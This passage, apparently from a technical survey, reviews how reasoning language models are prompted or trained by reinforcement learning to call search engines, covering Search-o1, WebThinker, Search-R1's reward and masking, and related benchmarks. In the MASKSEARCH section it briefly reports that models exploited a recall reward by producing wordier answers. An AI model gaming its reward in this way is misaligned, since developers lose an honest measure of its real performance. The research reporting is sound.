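The Search-o1 paper also varied the number of documents each search returned. On the reasoning tasks overall, Search-o1 with one document per search beat one-shot RAG with ten. This suggests that a page fetched for a specific need helps more than several fetched for the whole question. The comparison isn't exact, though, because Search-o1 can search several times in a run and only it had the condensing pass.

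### What reasoning training contributed

Li and colleagues also gave the search loop, without the condensing pass, to Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size and family as QwQ. They told it to think step by step. This is close to a matched comparison, and the result depends on the type of question. On all five reasoning tasks, Qwen2.5 did worse with the loop than with one-shot RAG, whereas QwQ did better. Li and colleagues conclude that ordinary models can't use search effectively on complex reasoning tasks.

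The advantage disappears on the six factual sets, where both models average 43.8% exact matches with the same loop. Qwen2.5 was slightly ahead on three sets and QwQ on the other three. So reasoning training helped the model fit searches into a long problem, but it made no measurable difference when the main task was finding facts, even on multi-hop questions. This counts against the idea that skill at decomposing mathematics problems carries over to planning a search. Perhaps two to four hops are too few for a difference to show, since a prompted chain of thought can already handle them.

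Instruction alone also needs a fairly capable model. *OASES* (2026) applied Search-o1's method to versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which are not reasoning models. The smaller one averaged 3.4 on a 100-point measure of overlap with reference answers, against 22.8 for Search-R1, which trains the model to search. At 3 billion parameters, the gap narrowed, with scores of 28.0 and 33.3.

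### WebThinker: browsing and writing reports

A search engine often returns a page that only links to the page with the answer. *WebThinker* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the condensing pass with a "Deep Web Explorer". When the reasoning model requests information in its main trace, the same model starts a second trace, in which it can run further searches, click links and read the linked pages. Once it has found enough, it returns a short answer to the main trace. For the *Parasite* question, it could open a short profile of Bong, follow a link to a full biography and return only the university.

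The experiments used a newer version of QwQ-32B. On GAIA, a set of research tasks for AI assistants, the model solved 22.3% without search, 32.0% with one-shot RAG, 39.8% with Search-o1 and 44.7% with WebThinker before any further training. On WebWalkerQA, where the answers lie several clicks deep in websites, the figures were 4.3%, 31.2%, 34.1% and 41.9%. Search-o1's margin over fixed pipelines on GAIA is smaller than the comparison with one-shot RAG suggests, because a program that retrieved repeatedly and decided after each round whether to continue solved 35.0%, five fewer of the 103 questions than Search-o1.

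WebThinker can also write reports while it searches. The reasoning model decides when to draft a section, check the report or revise it, and an ordinary model does the writing, using the pages saved so far. The reasoning model doesn't have the report in its input, so it has to keep track of progress in its trace. On 30 open-ended questions, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o gave the untrained system's reports an average of 8.0 out of 10, compared with 7.9 for Google's Gemini Deep Research. A difference of 0.1 on 30 questions is too small to rank the two. When the system wrote without the drafting tool, its score fell to 6.6, a larger difference.

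Some reasoning models needed training as well as instructions. The WebThinker team first trained smaller models, which had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, on 7,800 example runs by the QwQ version to make their tool use stable. A model can evidently learn to write long chains of thought without learning to follow a search format reliably.

### Newer models under instruction

Newer models do better, but they make a less clean test because many developers, including OpenAI with o3, now train their models to use tools. For *GSM-Agent*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025) took easy school mathematics problems, removed the facts and scattered them over a database of about 32,000 documents. They kept only problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could solve when given the right documents, so the arithmetic was simple and the difficulty was in finding the facts.

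With plain instructions, o3 solved 68% of problems and GPT-5 solved 67%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, solved 38% and made about three tool calls per problem, while o3 made thirteen. Kimi-K2-Instruct, which was built for tool use but doesn't write a long reasoning trace, solved 37%. Reasoning training alone evidently doesn't determine how persistently a model searches. o3's searching was also not always well directed. It found all the needed documents on only 53% of problems, and on those it made about five more calls on average after finding them.

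*How Harnesses Reshape Agentic Search* (Wang, Wang et al., November 2026) tested several of that year's large models in a search loop taken from Search-R1. It measured the share of the documents needed for an answer that ended up in the final selection, and did not score the answers. GLM-5.2 found 72.0% on average and Kimi K3 66.7%, while one-shot retrieval found 42.0%. A harness that records the evidence found and the searches made, and shows this record to the model at each step, raised GLM-5.2's score to 83.1% with no extra training. GPT-OSS-120B gained only about one point from the same change. Scores for instruction-only search therefore depend on both the model and the harness.

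### Whether the searches come at the right moments

These experiments show that a reasoning model can use search on demand. When given a format, it writes workable queries, and the results often improve its answers. The experiments don't show that the model searches when it should, because a correct answer gets the same score whether the model searched once or six times.

Li and colleagues print three example traces from Search-o1. All three reach the right answer, but each includes a search of doubtful value. In the chemistry example, the model searched for a reaction that it had just described correctly. In a mathematics problem, it looked up a formula for the tangent of a multiple angle, decided the formula was impractical for a multiple of 2023, and found the answer from the pattern in small cases. The third question was whether the bands Goo Goo Dolls and Echosmith formed in the same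 city. Two searches were enough, since one band came from Buffalo, New York, and the other from California. The model ran at least three more, including one on whether Echosmith had ties to Buffalo, until it reached its limit.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Do not Guess*, give a rough estimate of how often models search for what they already know. They ran Qwen3 models, without further training, in a loop like Search-o1's, including a condensing pass, and used a separate probe to estimate whether the model could have answered each query from memory. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the probe gave high confidence to more than 40% of the queries. Making the model answer the most confident tenth from memory lowered its score on HotpotQA by only 0.6 points, so those searches were nearly worthless. Doing the same with the top fifth lowered it by 5.2 points, so high confidence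 did not always mean that a search was unnecessary. Smaller models made the opposite mistake, searching less than the large ones although they knew less. The 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 1.7 searches per question, against 3.0 for the largest, and often made up an answer instead.

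## Training the model to search by reinforcement learning

Instructions can tell a model how to search, but they don't change its weights. Reinforcement learning can change the weights based on how well the searches turn out, if the model searches during training. In 2025 several groups extended R1-Zero's training method to include searches. Much later work copies one of these extensions, *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), or uses it as a baseline. *Search-R1* started from ordinary Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, which had no R1-style reasoning training, so they had to learn reasoning and searching together.

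### The Search-R1 loop

A rollout is one complete attempt at a question. In Search-R1 it runs like this:

1. A template tells the model to reason between two markers every time it gets new information. If the model then lacks some knowledge, it can write a query between two other markers. Otherwise it gives a short answer.
2. When the model closes a query, the harness pauses it, searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and inserts the three best passages into the text.
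3. The model reasons about the passages, then searches again or answers.
4. If the model writes neither a proper query nor an answer, the harness inserts "My action is not correct. Let me rethink."
5. The rollout ends with the answer, or after four actions.

The template allows unlimited searches, but the limit of four actions leaves room for only three before the answer. Jin and colleagues left out advice on reflection and problem solving so that any habits that appeared would come from the training. Search-R1 puts retrieved passages straight into the main trace, without a condensing pass like Search-o1's, so the model has to judge them there.

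### The objective and the mask

Training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to maximise

$$\mathrm{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\big\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $x$ is a question and $y$ the whole rollout, which the model $\pi_\theta$ and the search engine $\mathcal{R}$ produce between them. The first term is the average reward. The second is a small penalty ($\beta$ is 0.001) for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. What is new compared with training on mathematics is $\mathcal{R}$, because the text of a rollout now depends partly on what the engine returns. Nobody can compute a gradient through a search engine, but this method doesn't need one, since it adjusts only the probabilities of the model's own words.

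The outcome reward $r$ depends only on whether the model's answer exactly matches the reference answer, so the model gets no separate reward for writing a good query or finding the right page.

A rollout mixes the model's own tokens with passages from Wikipedia. If training treated them alike, a right answer would make the model more likely to write those passages itself, and a wrong answer would make it less likely, although the model chose none of the words in them. Search-R1 therefore gives each token a mask $I$, which is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for retrieved ones. With group relative policy optimization (GRPO), rollout $i$ contributes

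$$J_i = \frac{1}{\sum_t I_{i,t}} \sum_t I_{i,t}\, \min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\,\hat{A}_i\Big)$$

$\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the updated weights divided by its probability before the update, and $\hat{A}_i$ is the rollout's advantage. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than about 20% in the favoured direction in one update. The model still reads the masked passages, and they influence what it writes next.

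Averaged over seven question sets, the mask raised the share of answers that were exactly right from 34.3% to 43.1% for the 7B model and from 26.2% to 30.3% for the 3B model. Other groups have also used the mask in supervised training. *SearchArt* (2026), which trains a 27-billion-parameter search agent first on example runs and then by reinforcement learning, leaves the tool's responses out of the loss in the first stage.

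### Two rollouts through an update

Jin and colleagues illustrate what the reward acts on with a question that asks for the city and state where the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. The reference answer is "McComb, Mississippi". A comparison model trained without search named Beyoncé and answered "Houston". The Search-R1 model searched for "Curious fragrance information" and got a passage naming Britney Spears. It then searched for "Britney Spears birthplace", found McComb, Mississippi, ran one more search on McComb's location, and answered correctly.

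Suppose a group of five training rollouts includes two like these, and the other three are also wrong. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The correct rollout gets an advantage of +2, and each wrong one gets −0.5.

In the correct rollout, the +2 applies to every token the model wrote, so its thoughts, three queries and answer become more probable. The passages about Spears and McComb have a mask of 0 and contribute nothing. In the Houston rollout, the −0.5 applies to the sentence naming Beyoncé and to the answer. After the update, the model should be slightly more likely to begin with a query when a question describes somebody without naming them, and slightly less likely to supply a name from memory. Training repeats this for 500 steps with a batch size of 512.

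The update also reinforces the third search, which added nothing. Jin and colleagues interpret this search as the model verifying its answer, but in the trace the model writes that it needs to find out which city and state "McComb, Mississippi" is. Whether the model was checking or confused, the redundant query gets the same +2 as the useful ones. Useful queries can also be penalized. If a rollout made both useful searches and then answered "McComb", it would fail the exact match, and its good queries would get −0.5, just like the guess about Beyoncé.

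Search-R1's default algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), assigns credit a little more selectively. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward from the text so far. With Search-R1's settings, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. For example, with invented numbers, if the critic predicts 0.3 at the start and 0.9 after a passage names McComb, and the final reward is 1, the tokens of the first query get an advantage of +0.7 and those of the third only +0.1. The third query's advantage is still positive because the reward doesn't penalize extra queries.

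### What training with search gained

The table shows the percentage of exactly right answers, averaged over the same seven question sets. The first three rows are prompted models, and the last two started from base models, which have only learned to predict text.

| Method | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from memory | 13.4 | 18.1 | 22.7 |
| One-shot RAG | 27.0 | 30.4 | 28.1 |
| Search-o1 (instruction only) | 25.5 | 20.6 | 31.0 |
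| Reinforcement learning without search | 22.9 | 27.6 | 35.7 |
| Search-R1 | 30.3 | 43.1 | 47.9 |

The models in the fourth row are the important control because they trained on the same questions with the same kind of reward but could only reason. Access to search therefore added 15.5 points at 7B. At that size, instruction without training did worse than a single fixed search, so training clearly matters for small models. The 3B model gained much less. On Bamboogle, a small set of two-hop questions, it got 8.8% right, barely more than one-shot RAG's 8.0%.

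Small differences between such runs mean little. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) reran the 7B recipe in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* and got an average of 40.3%, 2.8 points below the original. Training also sometimes collapses. When this happened, Jin and colleagues went back to the last stable version of the model.

During training, the 7B model's responses first got shorter, as it dropped filler, and then longer, as it learned to search more often. Either fixing under-search or drifting into over-search should produce that pattern. When Xu and colleagues compared training algorithms, a 7B model trained with PPO averaged 1.96 searches on questions that need a single fact, while one trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm from 1992, averaged 1.02. Both models got 52.0% of those questions right. The second search didn't improve accuracy on average, but the outcome reward didn't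 remove it, and whether the model made it depended on the algorithm.

The model can learn the search loop from relatively few questions. In a follow-up study, *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained the 3B model on subsets of the questions. With one question, it never learned to search and scored 14.3%. It scored 29.5% with 100 questions, 37.3% with 1,000, and only slightly more, 38.4%, with 10,000. Most of the gain probably comes from learning when to search and how to use the result, which doesn't require seeing many facts.

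### Rewards for format and for retrieval

*Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) questions the assumption, encouraged by Search-R1's success, that rewarding answers is enough to teach a model to search. It notes that few studies had examined this assumption. The follow-up by Jin and colleagues tested two additions to the reward.

The first is a format reward, $\lambda_f$. A right answer earns 1 in the right format but only $1 - \lambda_f$ in the wrong one. A wrong answer in the right format earns $\lambda_f$ instead of 0. The model can therefore learn even when every answer in a group is wrong, because rollouts with properly written queries score higher than those without them. The table gives average scores in percent. "Instruct" models have had further training to follow instructions.

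| Starting model | PPO, outcome only | PPO, with format reward | GRPO, outcome only | GRPO, with format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 30.3 | 38.9 | 31.2 | 38.2 |
| 3B instruct | 32.5 | 33.4 | 33.6 | 31.9 |
| 7B base | 43.1 | 43.4 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| 7B instruct | 38.5 | 37.0 | 39.6 | 37.8 |
| 14B base | 47.9 | 45.9 | 46.2 | 49.1 |
| 14B instruct | 43.3 | 45.6 | 44.6 | 47.1 |

The format reward helped base models in five of six cases, by 7 to 9 points in three of them. The exception was the 14B base model under PPO, which did worse with it. The reward also made the 7B instruct model worse under both algorithms. Jin and colleagues picked the best of four values of $\lambda_f$ for each model size, which favours the runs with the reward, but the three large gains are too big for this selection to explain. They fit the idea that a base model first has to learn to write a valid query.

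The second addition is a reward of 0.1 for retrieving a passage that contains the correct answer. It lowered the 7B base model's average from 43.4% to 41.9% with PPO and from 42.0% to 41.0% with GRPO. The 3B model's average fell 4.9 points with PPO and rose 0.3 with GRPO. Larger values of this reward lowered performance more. Jin and colleagues conclude that the model already learns to write good queries from the outcome reward, because a query that finds the answer usually leads to a correct response.

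That conclusion is broader than the test supports. The retrieval reward applied only when the final answer was wrong, so it couldn't favour right answers based on evidence over lucky guesses, and it narrowed the reward gap between right and wrong rollouts. A passage can also contain the right string by chance. For a question about where someone was born, any page mentioning the town would count.

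A reward can also cause problems that have little to do with search. Xu and colleagues replaced exact match with F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, and found that training collapsed because the model stopped giving answers. They attribute this to missing and wrong answers both earning zero. However, a guess would sometimes earn something, so the reward still favoured answering, and the collapse looks more like instability. Deducting 0.1 for a rollout with no answer and 0.1 for a rollout with no search raised the 7B model's score from 39.1% to 42.9%. The no-search penalty discourages the model from answering directly even when it knows the answer.

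### Paying for evidence

*R-Search* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewards the model for the evidence it takes from the documents. The model copies out the relevant facts before it answers. A frozen model from another family, Llama-3.2-3B, then answers the question from that evidence, and the F1 score of its answer is the evidence reward. A policy that guesses correctly from memory but writes down irrelevant evidence should lose this part of the reward, unless Llama can also answer from memory.

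Like Search-R1, R-Search masks the retrieved passages, but it does not mask the evidence, because the model wrote it. Training therefore reinforces how the model selects facts as well as how it searches for them.

The gains over a version of Search-R1 trained on the same questions were small. The overall average was 53.6 against 52.3 at 7B, and 47.6 against 47.3 at 3B. The 7B model did better than Search-R1 on MuSiQue, the hardest multi-hop set (31.4% exact matches against 25.8%), and worse on Bamboogle (42.4% against 47.2%). When Zhao and colleagues removed the evidence step and its reward, F1 on 2WikiMultihopQA fell from 72.6 to 66.6 for the 3B model but only from 77.7 to 77.5 for the 7B model. Because they removed both together, it is unclear whether the reward helped or whether writing the evidence down was enough.

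### How the search engine shapes the habit

A model trained with useless search results learns to stop searching, as expected from the arithmetic of outcome rewards. In the follow-up study, Jin and colleagues trained the same 7B base model with four search engines. The first returned random passages. The second, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the query. The other two used E5, which compares vectors as Lewis and colleagues' retriever did, one with approximate search and the other with exact search.

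| Engine in training | Retrieval recall (%) | Right answers (%) | Search habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0.0 | 24.1 | Soon stops searching |
| BM25 | 17.6 | 35.2 | Searches more and more often |
| E5, approximate | 26.1 | 37.9 | Moderate |
| E5, exact | 30.4 | 43.0 | Moderate |

The model trained on random passages learned to search little, and it scored close to the 27.6% of the model trained without any search. The model trained with BM25 learned to search repeatedly, presumably because several attempts at a query sometimes found what one attempt didn't. Both models adapted to their training engines, so how often they search doesn't reflect what they know. A developer who saw only the finished model could easily mistake this adaptation for a judgement about the question.

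Retrieving too many passages per search can also hurt performance. In the original Search-R1 experiments, the 7B model averaged 37.5% with one passage per search, 43.1% with three and 40.0% with five. Jin and colleagues suspect that the model learned to rely less on what it retrieved because five passages contained more noise.

The learned skills transferred to other engines. Models trained with BM25 or E5 all improved when they could use Google Search at test time. On short factual questions from SimpleQA, the average score rose from 25.9% with exact E5 to 58.2% with Google, a far larger gain than any change of reward produced. On GPQA, Google barely helped (29.5% to 31.3%).

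### Whether a reasoning model learns to search better

Jin and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill reasoning models started this kind of training at a disadvantage to Qwen2.5 base models of the same size. If reasoning habits carried over to search, the reasoning models should have had a head start.

| Starting model | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 43.4 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 34.4 | 10.0 |
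| Qwen2.5-14B base | 45.9 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 43.2 | 32.1 |

The 7B reasoning model rarely searched early in training. Without successful searches it got no reward for searching, so it learned slowly under PPO and collapsed under GRPO. Jin and colleagues attribute this to its weaker ability to follow instructions, including the format for calling the search engine. WebThinker's smaller reasoning models had similar trouble and needed example runs before they used their tools reliably.

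This result is weak evidence about models like R1 itself. DeepSeek-AI made the distilled models by training Qwen models to imitate R1's written outputs, without large-scale reinforcement learning, so they may have learned the style of long reasoning but not the skills behind it. The 7B comparison is also poorly matched, because DeepSeek-AI's 7B model started from a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics. The 14B model started from the ordinary Qwen2.5, and at that size the gap under PPO shrank to 2.7 points. The length limit may also have contributed, since Search-R1 allowed 500 tokens per response and a model used to traces of several thousand tokens could reach the limit before it wrote a query.

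In *CAS*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen3-8B, a newer model with an optional thinking mode, averaged 40.0% on seven question sets after Search-R1's training. The instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has no thinking mode, had reached 39.6% on the same sets with GRPO. The two models differ in size, generation and much else, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

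Xu and colleagues removed the instruction to reason before every action and told ordinary Qwen2.5 models to search or answer directly. The 7B average rose from 40.3% to 42.2% and the 3B average from 28.9% to 29.7%. These gains are within the noise, and at 7B the reasoning template remained better on two of the four multi-hop sets. Still, written reasoning evidently didn't account for much of what Search-R1 learned. In one run that collapsed, the model had opened more and more reasoning blocks. Just before the collapse, the number of blocks correlated with the reward at 0.43, compared with about zero in a stable run, so PPO may have been crediting the blocks themselves.

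The most relevant positive evidence comes from QwQ-32B, which learned to reason largely by reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Ten Turns*, Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained it further with search and browsing tools to produce ASearcher. According to the paper's conference version, this training added 15.0 points on GAIA, the research tasks that WebThinker also used, and 22.4 points on xBench-DeepSearch, another set of hard search questions. A reasoning model already trained on mathematics and programming can therefore still improve a lot with practice at searching.

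Even this doesn't show that the earlier reasoning training helped. Gao and colleagues also trained ordinary 7B and 14B models, but these differed from QwQ in size, prompts and handling of past steps, and were trained only on a local collection of documents. To settle the question, researchers would need to take two models of the same size and family, one with large-scale reasoning training and one without, and train both to search on the same questions with the same tools.

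### Search training at scale

Search-R1 ran on one machine with eight processors and allowed four actions per question. Gao and colleagues argue that models trained under such limits learn only elementary strategies. On one GAIA question with four unknowns, a 32B version of Search-R1 put several unknowns into a single vague query and invented conclusions. QwQ under Search-o1's instructions found the right articles but missed the answer in them. ASearcher looked up one unknown at a time and checked its earlier conclusions after finding the answer. ASearcher's developers chose this single example, but it shows that making many searches is not the same as planning them well.

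Long rollouts slow ordinary training, because every rollout in a batch has to finish before the weights can change. If one rollout takes a hundred searches, the processors that handled the shorter ones sit idle. ASearcher keeps generating rollouts while the weights update, which made a limit of 128 turns practical. In the conference version, the longest rollouts had more than 100 tool calls and 400,000 tokens.

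Long searches also require hard questions, and Gao and colleagues used a model to write them. The model starts from a simple question such as "When was Michael P. Hein born?" and replaces the name with facts about the person. Hein becomes the county executive of Ulster County, New York, who let the Catskill Mountain Railroad keep running. The model then blurs a detail, changing the railroad's name to "a historic mountain railway". The answer stays the same, but no single query leads to it. This process turned 14,000 seed questions into 134,000, of which 25,600 needed external tools.

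*MASKSEARCH* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, is another way to give a model large amounts of search practice. It hides one to four names, dates, terms or numbers in a Wikipedia paragraph and trains the model to fill the gaps by searching. Any paragraph can become an exercise, with the hidden words as the answers. In a second stage, the model trains on HotpotQA with the usual reinforcement learning. Across six question sets, a 7B model trained in both stages averaged 71.0, compared with 67.7 for Search-R1. The gain was larger for a 1.5B model, 65.3 against 57.2.

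Those scores measure recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer, so a longer answer can score higher without being better. When Wu and colleagues tried recall as a reward, the models exploited it, so the researchers also tried a length penalty and a larger model as judge. Some of the reported gain could therefore come from wordier answers.

Many larger projects begin training with demonstrations. *FALCA* (2026) describes WebDancer-32B, another Tongyi agent, as trained first on sampled browsing runs and then by reinforcement learning. WebSailor-32B is trained in a similar order, on questions designed to be highly uncertain. Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B adds a stage of agent training before the usual fine-tuning.

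*VGR-Searcher* (2026) measured what the demonstrations contribute in a 9B model that uses search to answer questions about images. The untrained model got 48.3% right. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 58.1%, and demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning raised it to 68.9%. Demonstrations alone beat reinforcement learning alone on nine of ten test sets. In this setting, much of what looks like learned planning came from imitating a stronger system. ASearcher is a useful counterexample, since a later version, *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL*, reports using no commercial model for data or tools in training.

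The companies with the largest reasoning models have given much shorter accounts. In February 2025, OpenAI described its deep research agent as a version of o3 trained by reinforcement learning on difficult browsing and reasoning tasks, and credited this training with the agent's ability to plan a search over many steps and to backtrack. Two months later, OpenAI wrote that reinforcement learning had taught o3 and o4-mini how and when to use tools. Google attributed the skill of the Gemini research agent it released in December 2025 to scaling up reinforcement learning for multi-step search. Anthropic's 2025 account of Claude's research feature dealt mainly with prompts and with coordinating several agents.

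Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, gave more detail about Kimi-Researcher in June 2025. Reinforcement learning with search and other tools raised the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, from 8.6% to 26.9%. Moonshot used REINFORCE, the algorithm that led to fewer searches in Xu and colleagues' small experiments. It rewarded correct answers and penalized badly formed tool calls. Early steps received more credit in a short correct run than in a long one.

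These accounts support the view that frontier models are trained to search and don't rely only on skills learned from mathematics. They don't show how much the earlier reasoning training contributed, because none of the companies reported giving the same search training to a model without reasoning training. Outsiders also can't easily check OpenAI's statement about when to use tools, because it depends on which questions the models were trained on.

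ASearcher shows how much the choice of training questions can matter. From 304,000 existing multi-hop questions, Gao and colleagues kept 16,000. They dropped every question that a trained model failed in all 16 attempts, got right at least half the time, or could solve with at most one search. This filter suits a model that needs to learn persistence, but it also removes the questions on which the model could have learned to answer without searching.

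## Deciding whether to search

To search only when searching is worthwhile, a model has to estimate what it can recall and act on the estimate. Reasoning clearly improves recall. It also seems to improve the estimate, but there is much less evidence that it helps the model act on that estimate.

### Reasoning moves the knowledge boundary

A model that reasons first can recall facts that it misses when it answers at once, so the same weights can have more than one knowledge boundary. Gekhman and colleagues measured the difference with Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, which let the user switch reasoning on and off while keeping everything else the same. They used 1,000 hard factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 template-based questions from EntityQuestions. Each model answered every question up to 100 times in each mode, without search, and the researchers estimated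 the chance that at least one of $k$ answers was right.

Reasoning raised that chance for all three models on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Splitting questions into parts doesn't seem to explain the gain, since about 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact, and those labelled as multi-step or as requiring reasoning gained no more than the rest. For a search decision, the result for a single attempt matters most, because the user gets one answer rather than a hundred to choose from.

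Much of the single-attempt gain from reasoning doesn't depend on what the model writes. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning trace with "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original, accuracy rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the gain came partly from the extra computation and not just from being in reasoning mode. More filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens, but 4,000 or more lowered accuracy. Ordinary traces averaged 27.9% and 56.9% on the two sets, which suggests that filler alone provides at least three quarters of the single-attempt gain.

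Over many attempts, filler did much worse than real traces, which suggests that the content mattered there. To test this, the researchers extracted the facts from a trace, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the gain. For example, Gemini-2.5-Flash without reasoning named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. Its reasoning trace listed the kings in order. When given that list without the tenth entry, the model correctly answered Birendra, but when given meaningless text of the same length, it named the seventh king.

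Some of the facts a model recalls in its reasoning trace are false. Gekhman and colleagues checked each fact using Gemini-2.5-Flash with web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts ended in a right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably produce both false facts and wrong answers, which would inflate these gaps. The difference was smaller but in the same direction when they compared traces for the same question. This is still a correlation, because they did not insert false facts to test their effect.

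Choosing only traces whose facts all passed the check would raise accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. But the check itself uses web search, so this doesn't avoid searching.

In these results, reasoning raises $p_0$, the chance of a right answer without searching, so a model that makes the search decision before reasoning will underestimate what it can answer from memory. But even with reasoning, Gemini-2.5-Flash got about 72% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions wrong, and on questions that hard a model with a decent search engine should nearly always search.

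### When thinking overturns a right answer

An average gain can hide losses on individual questions. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran five sizes of Qwen3 on TriviaQA with thinking on and off, again without search. The table shows the percentage of questions with each combination of results.

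| Model size | Wrong both ways | Thinking corrects the answer | Thinking spoils the answer | Right both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 63.0 | 12.3 | 5.4 | 19.3 |
| 4B | 48.1 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 34.0 |
| 8B | 36.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 44.7 |
| 14B | 30.4 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 52.4 |
| 32B | 28.6 | 10.2 | 6.3 | 54.9 |

Thinking spoiled some of the 8B model's correct answers but corrected more wrong ones, raising accuracy by about four points. Some of these changes would also occur between two runs in the same mode, because models sample their words at random. Still, when thinking spoiled an answer, the model had the right fact available but reasoned its way to a wrong one, and its traces often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "but I'm getting confused".

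Wang and colleagues' remedy is to change group relative policy optimization. The usual method compares thinking attempts only with one another, so the best attempt in a poor group still gets a high score. Their version also includes attempts without thinking in the group. Suppose a right answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, and one of four thinking attempts is right while all four direct answers are right. The average reward over the eight is 0.25, and the thinking attempts average −0.5, so training on this question favours answering directly. Wang and colleagues report better factual accuracy on six question sets with the 4B and 8B models, and no loss in mathematics.

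This trains a model to reason well about the information stored in its weights. Comparing attempts with and without a search in a similar way would show whether searching helped on a given question. Search-R1's groups can contain both kinds of attempt, but only if the model happens to produce both.

### Factual errors compared with earlier models

As of late 2026, nobody has shown that reasoning itself causes models to make up more facts, although people often say that reasoning models do so more than earlier models. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched 58 sources for a comparison in which one specified change improved a model's reasoning and made it less factual. Both models had to start from the same base, share all other training choices, and face the same questions and graders. None of the 58 sources met this standard. Successive products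 usually differ in data, rewards and much else, so a higher error rate in the newer one can't be attributed to its reasoning. Yu and colleagues add that not finding such a comparison doesn't show that there is no harm.

How a model is trained may affect its factual errors more than reasoning itself does. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* describes evidence that reinforcement learning alone, or imitation of examples alone, tends to add factual errors, while a full pipeline that combines them can reduce errors. The paper notes that the effect of full pipelines is still debated.

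Tests of finished models have given mixed results. *PhantomBench* (2026), which uses questions about things that don't exist, found that reasoning models had higher error rates than other models. They were more likely to abstain when asked directly whether something exists, but did much worse on the other types of prompt. *HalluHard* (2026), which uses long conversations with demands such as accurate citation, found that more capable models made fewer errors and that reasoning models differed clearly from the rest.

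In both tests, more reasoning within one model made little consistent difference. In *PhantomBench*, GPT-OSS-20B had a lower error rate at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one. *HalluHard* found no steady improvement with more reasoning effort, perhaps because the models then wrote longer answers with more claims. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 in an artificial grid world, where the correct answer is always known. Its error rate was 4.8% both with reasoning off and at the highest setting. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 7.2% without thinking to 8.1% at the maximum, mostly because of questions about causes. The grid world results are little evidence about recall, but they show that a longer trace does not generally prevent false statements.

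A false statement in a trace also doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) used another model to find the faulty step in each wrong answer, then turned any false fact there into a separate question. In nearly 70% of the cases with errors, the model answered that question correctly, so it knew the fact but its reasoning had led it to state something else. Whether a fact lies inside a model's knowledge boundary may therefore depend on what the model has just written, and a test that asks for each fact in isolation will overstate what the model can rely on partway through a long problem.

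### Whether doubt leads to help

A reasoning model that could tell a reasoning mistake from a missing fact could think longer about the first and search for the second. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, studied this in eight small models with up to 14 billion parameters, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. At about 13,400 points where a model wrote "wait", "hmm" or a similar word, they let it continue eight times from that word and eight times with such words banned. The smaller models expressed doubt often, but doing so improved their answers much less than it improved the larger models' answers. Expressing doubt helped mainly when some of the continuations already led to the right answer.

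The researchers then interrupted failed traces and inserted either a prompt to double-check, such as "Wait, is that correct?", a short piece of relevant information written by a stronger model that avoided giving away the answer, or information from an unrelated problem. Where none of the model's own continuations had succeeded, the prompt to double-check helped modestly, the relevant information helped a lot, and the unrelated information did little. This is good evidence that more thinking does little to make up for a missing fact. The experiment may exaggerate the value of an ordinary search, however, because the stronger model had seen the problem and chose exactly what to provide. Smaller models also made worse use of the information.

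Lee and colleagues went on to train Qwen3-4B to ask for help from stronger language models, which see only its query and not the problem. They call the trained model FlyBy-4B. The reward for an attempt is

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{right}]\,\big(1 - \lambda \hat{C}\big)$$
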